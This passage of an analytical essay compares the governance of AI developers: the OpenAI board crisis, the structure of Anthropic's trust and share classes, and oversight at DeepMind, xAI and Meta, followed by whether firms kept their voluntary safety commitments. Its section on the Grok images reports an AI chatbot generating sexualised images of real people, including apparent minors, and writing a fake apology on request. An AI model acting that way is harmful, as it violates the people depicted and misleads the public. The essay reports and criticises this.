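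The timing is an even bigger problem for this reading. Murati had written down complaints about Altman's management in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, and Sutskever had been thinking about removing him for about as long. The distrust existed before the directors acted, though their abruptness may have ended any chance of repairing the relationship. By the directors' account, the trouble began when Altman resisted ordinary oversight, which a steward should have little reason to fear.

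### When loyalty protects the manager

The conditions the theory favours may have worked against the board, because a leader with strong support from employees is hard to remove, whether or not he deserves that support. OpenAI's employees identified with its mission, and many admired Altman for reasons that had little to do with his title. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson counted both identification and this kind of personal power in favour of stewardship. Employees wrote in their letter that the board had "undermined our mission and company", and they believed they were defending the mission against the people legally responsible for it.

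Nine-tenths of the staff signed the letter, but not all of them did so out of confidence in Altman. Murati signed despite her complaints. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

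A small group of loyal employees can lead most of a company to leave. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and 20 will follow the chief executive anywhere. Another 30 will leave if they expect at least 20 colleagues to go, and 40 more will leave if they expect at least 50 to go. If everyone knows this, 90 people leave, although only 20 do so out of loyalty. As in a bank run, the others leave because they expect enough people to do the same. At OpenAI, Microsoft's job offers also made leaving much easier. Murati may have mattered so much because employees might have expected fewer colleagues to leave if she had publicly backed the board on the first day.

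### Money, silence and inexperience

A simpler explanation is money. Employees owned shares that would lose most of their value if the company collapsed, and a pending sale would have let them cash some in. Microsoft had committed $13 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls such groups "superstakeholders", meaning groups other than ordinary shareholders with large stakes in a start-up's future profits. OpenAI had protected its board from investors' votes, but it still depended on its employees and a supplier, Microsoft, that wanted it to make money.

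This argument persuasively explains the pressure on the board, but it doesn't establish what each person wanted. Sutskever held vested shares worth about $4 billion when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he was not worried about losing them. His later reversal could have come from either fear for his wealth or attachment to a company he had helped to build. For most employees, loyalty, money and fear of collapse were all reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the signatures which mattered most. Figures on how employees with little equity behaved would help, but none are public.

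The directors also explained themselves badly. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's lack of candour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. More openness would probably have won the board some support, though perhaps not enough. Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, and she continued to work for his return.

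The directors' inexperience made matters worse. Sutskever said they had rushed because they were new to "board matters", and that they had received poor legal advice. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and said a director should have contacted Microsoft beforehand. Both men had large financial interests in OpenAI, but WilmerHale also found that the board had acted without first notifying key people and had not foreseen the turmoil.

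These explanations are compatible. The directors' mistakes help to explain why they lost so quickly, and their dependence on the staff and Microsoft explains why those mistakes did so much damage. This one case shows that a board with full legal authority may be unable to enforce its decision, but not whether a better-prepared board would also have failed, or whether Altman was a steward whom the directors misjudged. If the board had gathered first-hand evidence, secured a successor and spoken to Microsoft, it might have succeeded, or Altman might have learned of the plan and organised against it sooner.

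### Who replaced the directors

| Date | Members of the nonprofit board |
| --- | --- |
| 16 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| 17 November 2023 | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| 29 November 2023 | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor |
| March 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Summers, Taylor |

Microsoft had a say in choosing the new board. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors, and Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started those conversations. GeekWire reports that he opposed two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined. Nadella described all this as advice that the board was free to ignore. But a candidate's ties to a competitor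 matter to an investor and have no obvious bearing on whether the candidate would protect the public.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that Microsoft also received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it has since given up. The new directors had more experience running large organisations, but Campbell testified that she was concerned they lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

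The board kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive. In March 2024 it adopted governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and created new committees. That month Taylor spoke of the board's role in "stewarding transformative technologies for the global good". The most useful reform may be an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, because it lets directors get information without relying on the chief executive or one unhappy colleague. None of the announced changes made OpenAI less dependent on its staff or investors, so directors who wanted to dismiss Altman again would still need a successor whom both groups would accept.

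## How far does Anthropic's trust constrain the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had to guard the mission, supervise the chief executive and choose their own successors. Anthropic divides this work between its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, and the board, which supervises the managers. The trustees own no Anthropic shares and do not sit on the board. They cannot run the company themselves, so the trust restrains Anthropic only as far as the directors it elects are willing and able to do so.

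### The 2023 design

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic, described the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* when it was new. They wrote that the founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The trust's purpose reflects that belief, since trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but have no duty to put safety first.

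Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim instead of particular people. It therefore has no beneficiary who can sue the trustees, as a child could if a trustee wasted money left by a grandparent. The company that the trust is supposed to restrain can go to court to enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public.

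Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the other trustees decide each year whether to keep them. They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

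The trust began with the right to elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, who described the whole arrangement as a "modest experiment", called this power a failsafe. The majority required would grow over time, on the reasoning that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

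### A majority that lasted about a month

By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, works out who elected each director before the company listed its shares. Ordinary shareholders chose Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares chose Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis.

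The trust's other seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May 2026, weeks after the trust appointed Narasimhan on 14 April. The trust's directors therefore seem to have held an actual majority for about a month, more than two years after the trust began. Morley and colleagues gave no dates for the milestones, so it is hard to tell how long the trust left its earlier rights unused. The trust did, however, leave Kreps's seat empty from May until at least late October.

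The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Amodeis and Razavi voted together, the trust's directors could not outvote them on an ordinary decision. The trustees may have wanted time to find the right person, and they were also recruiting members for the trust. But the company was close to a huge share sale, and that was a poor time to leave their majority unused.

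### What the registration statement added

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports an offer price of $83, a closing price of $88.91 the next day, and proceeds to the company of about $117 billion after costs. The filing sets out five classes of shares, which separate financial interest from control to an unusual degree.

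| Class | Who holds it | What the holders decide | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Up to 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has one share | Who fills four of the seven board seats | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which has one share | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | No |
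| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The seven founders are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not in the group, though Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). A majority of the group decides how the Class F share votes. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

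Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Four founders who together own less than 6% can decide most shareholder votes, and issuing more shares does not reduce their voting power. The founders' control ends if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. They can also choose to give it up ten years after the listing.

In the filing, Anthropic justifies this power by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). In the 1997 theory, the principal decides whether to trust a manager as a steward. Here, the company made that decision about the founders who run it, and public investors can only accept it or not buy the shares.

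The trust picks four directors, a majority of the board, but its control over one of them is also limited. When the trust picks this "designated" director, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and let employees vote on the matter. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) describes this arrangement, drawing on a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that job, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

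If only one seat works this way, the trust has three secure seats, the founders have three, and the employees may decide who holds the seventh. This count fits how the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

### Replacing the chief executive

Suppose the trustees came to believe that Dario Amodei was misleading the board about safety tests, much as OpenAI's directors distrusted Altman. The trustees could not dismiss him, but four of the seven directors could. If the trust had filled all four of its seats, its directors could together dismiss him without any other votes. If they hesitated, the trustees could start replacing them.

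The result changes if one seat is empty or its holder sides with the founders. A three-three tie would leave Amodei in his job, unless a conflict of interest barred him from voting. The trustees could try to appoint a firmer director to the designated seat, but the nominating committee could send that choice to the employees. Employees loyal to Amodei could then block the new director, or retain one the trustees wanted to remove.

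Even a successful dismissal might not end the chief executive's influence, because the founders could use their votes to keep him on the board as one of their three directors. His successor would then report to a board that included him and probably his sister.

The employee vote may still be an improvement on what happened at OpenAI, where staff had no formal say and could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a lawful way to object, and the trustees would learn where the staff stood before the company began to fall apart. Employees who join a competitor also lose their Class E shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). But they remain free to leave, and the vote would give a chief executive as popular as Altman another defence.

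### Delaying a model

The managers would probably win a dispute over a release date, because they make the decision unless someone stops them. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The filing is less clear about the directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, replied that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board.

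A board that supervises the managers can normally delay a release without an explicit right to do so, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. But an explicit right would help, because directors who lacked it might first have to establish that the decision was theirs. California's agreement with OpenAI avoids that dispute by naming a committee that can halt a release.

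The trustees would have even more trouble acting in time. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them in advance of certain actions. loops gives two examples, neither of which is an ordinary product launch: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Trustees who heard of a risky launch two weeks ahead could advise against it and press their directors to intervene. But they had left a seat empty for at least five months, so they could hardly find and elect new directors in two weeks.

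According to the filing, the trust's share carries no vote on general shareholder matters, so the trustees would have to work through the directors on a question such as a release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German shortly before the filing, made a broader claim than the filing supports, saying that the trust could block important decisions.

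The design is more useful if the directors themselves want to wait. Investors might lose billions from a delay, but they could not vote out the directors responsible. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote". The founders' 50.1% does not extend to the trust's four seats either. A cautious majority of directors would therefore have much more job security than the board of an ordinary listed company. Supporters reasonably count this as the structure's main achievement.

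### Ending the trust

凤凰网 reports that after the founders' control ends, the trust will continue until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or until it withdraws with the board's approval. This gives a threshold for the 2023 failsafe, at least for that period. While the founders are still in control, who can end the trust depends largely on whether their Class F votes count. If they do, the founders couldn't reach 85% alone with 50.1% of the vote, but they could block any attempt by investors.

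Even without the Class F share, the 85% supermajority needed to end the trust would be hard to assemble. Any group with more than 15% of the votes could block the proposal. The founders together own about a tenth of the company, and Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke. If the rule counts all shares rather than only those voted, shareholders who don't vote also help to keep the trust, and the proposal would fail if more than 15% of shares went unvoted.

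An attempt by investors to remove the trustees would therefore almost certainly fail. This weakens the common criticism that shareholders can override the trust whenever they dislike its decisions. It also weakens Fried and Reiter's contrast with Ben & Jerry's, because investors who needed 85% to remove the trustees would have little protection if the trustees acted rashly.

Future trustees pose a greater risk to the trust. Trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company, and a later group that saw no need for the trust could agree with the board to end its role. Reuters reports that even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. But directors of a benefit corporation have wide discretion over how to do so.

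### What outsiders can now check

Until October 2026 the public could read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation but not the agreements behind it. On 7 October loops complained that the trust agreement was secret, and noted that a separate voting agreement might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. Anthropic answered much of this complaint on 26 October by filing documents that, according to Rijo, include its charter and bylaws, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Lawyers can now check claims about the trustees' powers against the text.

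The trustees' conduct is much harder to assess. The agreements set out what trustees may ask for, but they don't show whether the company has refused a request or whether the trustees have ever objected after receiving advance notice. The public learned only through a lawsuit that OpenAI's safety committee had twice delayed a model. Anthropic's trustees may have been equally firm, or they may never have opposed the managers on anything important.

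### Who the trustees are

Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Four of the five places were filled when it made that statement:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
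- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Stubbs has the scientific training to question technical evidence, and the trustees can ask the company for resources, which might include expert help. Their main task is to choose good directors, which requires judgement about people more than knowledge of neural networks. Their current choices, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, have run or financed large companies, and Narasimhan knows a heavily regulated industry well, but none of the three made his career in AI safety, so they do not fill the gap. If the managers understated a danger, the trustees and their directors might all miss it.

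Nobody is both a trustee and a director at Anthropic, so the trust does much better than OpenAI's Foundation on managerial distance. The separation is slightly greater than at the most profitable Danish companies. The trustees are independent enough to judge the board's work, but they rely on others to tell them what is happening.

Frazier calls the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. He notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. This would matter even if the founders chose none of the four current trustees, because each group of trustees selects the next.

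### Patience and good faith

Of the things stewardship theory values, Anthropic's structure does most to protect a long time horizon. Investors can't replace the board after a bad quarter. Once the founders' special share has gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so nobody will be able to replace every director at one annual election. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on this structure, but the money it raised has also relieved some. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand before the sale. With the proceeds, Anthropic has nearly $250 billion, which makes it much harder for any one investor to threaten it as Weiss imagines.

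Financial pressure could still push the company to favor short-term results. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times its cash. Google can make up to $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, and Anthropic could miss one by delaying a model. Zinner reports that only $10 billion of this conditional funding remained after Google bought shares in November, so this threat has shrunk. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't work out what a delay would cost. Competition may push Anthropic toward the short term more than any contract does. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic presents AI that helps to build better AI as the core of its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

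The founders' shareholdings offer some evidence about their motives. At the closing price on 20 November, each founder's stake was worth about $21 billion, so their pledge to give away 80% would still leave each of them more than $4 billion. The pledge would not reduce their control, because their 50.1% of the vote comes from a share that has no financial value. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their stock and still keep control. They have pledged most of their wealth but arranged to keep their power for at least a decade, if enough of them stay.

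Founders might make this choice because they sincerely expect anyone who replaced them to care less about safety, or simply because they want to stay in charge. The trust is supposed to make their motives matter less, and it partly succeeds because four determined directors could overrule the founders on any decision that belongs to the board. But the trustees would have to fill all their seats, learn of the problem from a company the founders run, and keep enough employees on their side. Those conditions are hardest to meet when the founders are acting in bad faith.

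## What happens where founders or a parent company keep control?

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust deserve credit for their companies' good conduct only if developers without such bodies behave worse. The two companies can be compared with Google DeepMind, which is controlled by its parent company, and with xAI and Meta, which are controlled by their founders.

### DeepMind's search for independence

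When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence, reportedly because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the negotiations in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work.

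Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has superiors who can overrule him on safety, whether by stopping a release he wants or by insisting on one he opposes. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, answers to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the shareholder votes between them. None of these people has a benefit corporation director's duty to weigh the public's interests.

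### Google's promise about weapons

Google made its best-known AI promise in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department. It did not renew the contract, and Pichai published a list of applications that Google would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list included surveillance that violated international norms and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people.

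Google removed its list of banned AI uses on 4 February 2025. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. Outsiders could check the ban more easily than they can check this promise, because a weapons contract would have shown that Google had broken the ban, but Google decides how much oversight is appropriate.

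In a blog post defending the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. The post also says that "democracies should lead in AI development", and Google referred Love, Solon and Alba to it when they asked for comment for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC accused Google of breaking its promise. Fortune noted in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing is suggestive but does not establish why Google acted, and Google did at least make the change openly and give reasons.

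Google needed nobody else's permission to drop the ban. An independent DeepMind might have kept it, but Hassabis publicly endorsed dropping it. He may have changed his mind or been defending his employer's decision.

### xAI's brief life as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation that was supposed to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year and required xAI to publish a report on its public impact. These duties were stricter than Delaware's.

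xAI reportedly gave up this status in 2024, and the change attracted so little attention that Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as a public benefit corporation the following May. The public can hardly rely on a legal purpose if a company can abandon it without most people noticing.

In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in exchange for shares. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that by then xAI owned the social network X and had billions of dollars in debt.

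SpaceX expected Musk to have about 82% of the votes after it sold shares to the public, according to its draft prospectus from June, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the holders of that class elect just over half of the directors. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chair, and he owns most of the class, so nobody can remove him without his vote.

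Shareholders can't easily sue either. To sue on SpaceX's behalf, they need 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the planned offer price. Shareholders of a listed Delaware benefit corporation never need more than $2 million in shares to sue over its public purpose.

This much control could also protect the public. Musk could delay a dangerous model for a year, and no investor could force him to release it. OpenAI's directors had far less security when they dismissed Altman. SpaceX also tells investors that it may fund long-term projects even if other uses of the money would pay off sooner. Founder control therefore lets a steward plan unusually far ahead, but it leaves no remedy if the founder doesn't act as a steward.

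### The Grok images

xAI faced a public test of its conduct shortly before the merger. In late 2025 users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. One image, generated on 28 December, showed two girls who looked between 12 and 16 in sexualised clothing. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January that the company had said nothing for days. A supposed apology had circulated, but Grok had generated it at a user's request.

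On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Researchers had found that Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, according to Nolan (2026). The separate Grok app still generated images for non-subscribers, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted.

The company introduced stronger measures within a week. Its safety team said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to DW. Only the editing rule went beyond what the law required, since it applied everywhere. TechSpot cited a report by The Verge that, despite the restrictions, people in Britain could still use free accounts to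 undress women in photographs.

Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, which did not address the complaints about children in sexualised clothing or about adults. In April 2026 he ignored a summons from French prosecutors, while investigations continued in Britain, Brazil, Canada and California, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026).

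The company had designed Grok to be less restrained than it could have been. In its June prospectus, SpaceX still listed a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode among Grok's features. It said these modes gave users more flexibility and control, and warned investors that they increased the risk of exploitative images, lawsuits and losing access to some markets.

SpaceX has reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). Even if all of that concerned Grok, it would be about 0.04% of the combined company's value at the merger. The threat of losing access to whole countries probably matters more to SpaceX.

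The visible pressure on xAI came from governments, journalists and the public. There is no public sign that a director or investor made the company act. Benefit-corporation status might have forced xAI to publish an account of the harm, but it probably would not have prevented the harm, because Musk would still have controlled the company.

### Meta's arithmetic

Meta makes a more modest claim than the other developers. In its proxy statement, Meta (2026) described its mission as building "the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible". Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is both chair and chief executive. He holds more than 61% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal published by PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*.

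At its annual meeting on 27 May 2026, Meta counted 1.76 billion Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, which have ten. The Class B shares made up 16% of the shares represented but carried 66% of the votes. Zuckerberg holds almost all of them, according to Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a pension investor's statement of how it would vote. If every Class A vote at the meeting had been cast for a proposal and every Class B vote against it, the proposal would have lost by almost two to one.

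Outside shareholders' proposals at Meta included a report on the risks of how it uses data for AI, executive pay that reflects child safety, and one vote per share. Meta's board recommended voting against all the shareholder proposals, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary*, and Barchart reports that they failed. Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company invest for the long term without worrying about a shareholder revolt. Railpen replies that research has found any early advantages of shares with unequal voting rights fade quickly.

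In February 2025, Meta published a safety framework in which it promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, such as enabling a catastrophic cyberattack or biological attack, if it could not reduce the danger. Meta's own leaders decide whether a model poses such a risk. If they decided wrongly, Meta's directors could in principle overrule or dismiss Zuckerberg, which SpaceX's directors cannot do to Musk. But Zuckerberg could then use his votes to replace them.

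### Comparing the formal constraints

| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive? | Must directors weigh the public's interests? | Who can stop a release the chief executive wants? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Yes | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose seats the trust fills | Yes | Probably the board, though it may lack an explicit right |
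| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | No | Alphabet's management |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Musk himself | No | In practice, nobody inside the company |
| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | No | The board, with the same weakness |

On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly more constrained than xAI and Meta. DeepMind's chief executive does answer to superiors, but they run a business with an incentive to sell what he builds. Anthropic and Meta are more alike than they appear in the table, because founders control most general shareholder votes at both, though Anthropic's founders can't fill the trust's board seats.

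It is much harder to tell whether these constraints improve conduct. Google had no outside body to object when it dropped its weapons pledge, but OpenAI also rewrote its promises while a charity controlled it. xAI's handling of the Grok images looks bad, but xAI also had a social network on which such images could spread at once, and a founder who wanted a less restrained chatbot. Either could explain the scandal even if the voting structure played no part.

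Founders' values make comparison harder still, because people who care about safety may be more likely to set up unusual structures. Suppose half of 100 founders are careful. Whatever their company's structure, careful founders hold back a dangerous product 80% of the time and the others 20%. If 40 of the careful founders and 10 of the others adopt a special structure, companies with one will hold back 68% of the time and companies without one 32%. The structures look very effective, although they have no effect. Scores that rank developers' safety practices can mislead in the same way.

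Differences in funding complicate the comparison in the other direction. Quartr puts Meta's profit for the first quarter of 2026 at $26.8 billion, so Meta can fund much of its AI work without new investors. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money, which makes caution harder for them. Even if they behaved no better than Meta, their governance structures might still be offsetting some of that financial pressure.

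DeepMind and xAI are the cases that come closest to separating the effects of founders' wishes from the effects of company structure. DeepMind's founders wanted more independence and Alphabet refused, so their case shows what happened when founders had that preference but no special structure. The independent DeepMind they proposed never existed, so it can't be used for comparison. xAI had the same founder before and after it gave up its public purpose, which should make the comparison cleaner. But it began offering Grok to users only in November 2023 and dropped its benefit corporation status the next year, too soon for anyone to see how it would have handled a scandal under that status.

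## Have developers kept their published safety commitments?

Whether a developer keeps its published promises is a more direct test of its conduct than its legal structure. Stewards should keep their promises even when there is no penalty for breaking them, as was the case for the main promises AI developers made in 2023 and 2024.

### The promises, and which ones outsiders can check

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not among the 16. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated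 sound and images, issue public reports, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including all five developers compared earlier, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

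| Promise | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- |
| Join a body for sharing information about risks (White House) | Who has joined, but not what they share |
| Reward people who report flaws in AI systems (White House) | Whether the company advertises a reward |
| Report publicly on new models (White House) | Whether a report exists, though a company can argue that a model is not covered |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Very little, because full disclosure could help thieves |
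| Empower safety teams and protect children (White House) | Almost nothing, because the promise sets no standard |
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 (Seoul) | Whether the document exists, and when it appeared |
| Do not build or release a model whose risks the company cannot mitigate (Seoul) | Very little, unless the company sets measurable limits and publishes its test results |

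The promises that matter most in a catastrophe are among the hardest to check. Anyone can find out whether a company has a safety framework, but outsiders may have no way of knowing that one of its models came close to a dangerous limit.

### Evidence on the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered these from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed and settled the rest.

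OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest (13%). The average for all 16 companies was 53%.

These figures measure public evidence of compliance, so a company that published nothing about a commitment is treated as not having kept it. That can be unfair, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done. For example, the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe. Others hardly develop models of their own and have few weights to protect.

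The method can also produce scores that are too high. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

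The results for individual questions are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they had empowered their safety teams. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for risk assessments.

### Did the promised safety frameworks appear?

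Most Seoul signatories kept their promise to publish a framework, though some were late. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a framework in September 2024, five months before the deadline. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, over half of them that year. The companies did this without any threat of a fine, which is evidence in their favour.

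Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six signatories that had published no safety framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Neither had published one by mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

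A company can keep its promise to publish a framework even if the framework is weak. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm commitment such as "we will" than for "we may consider".

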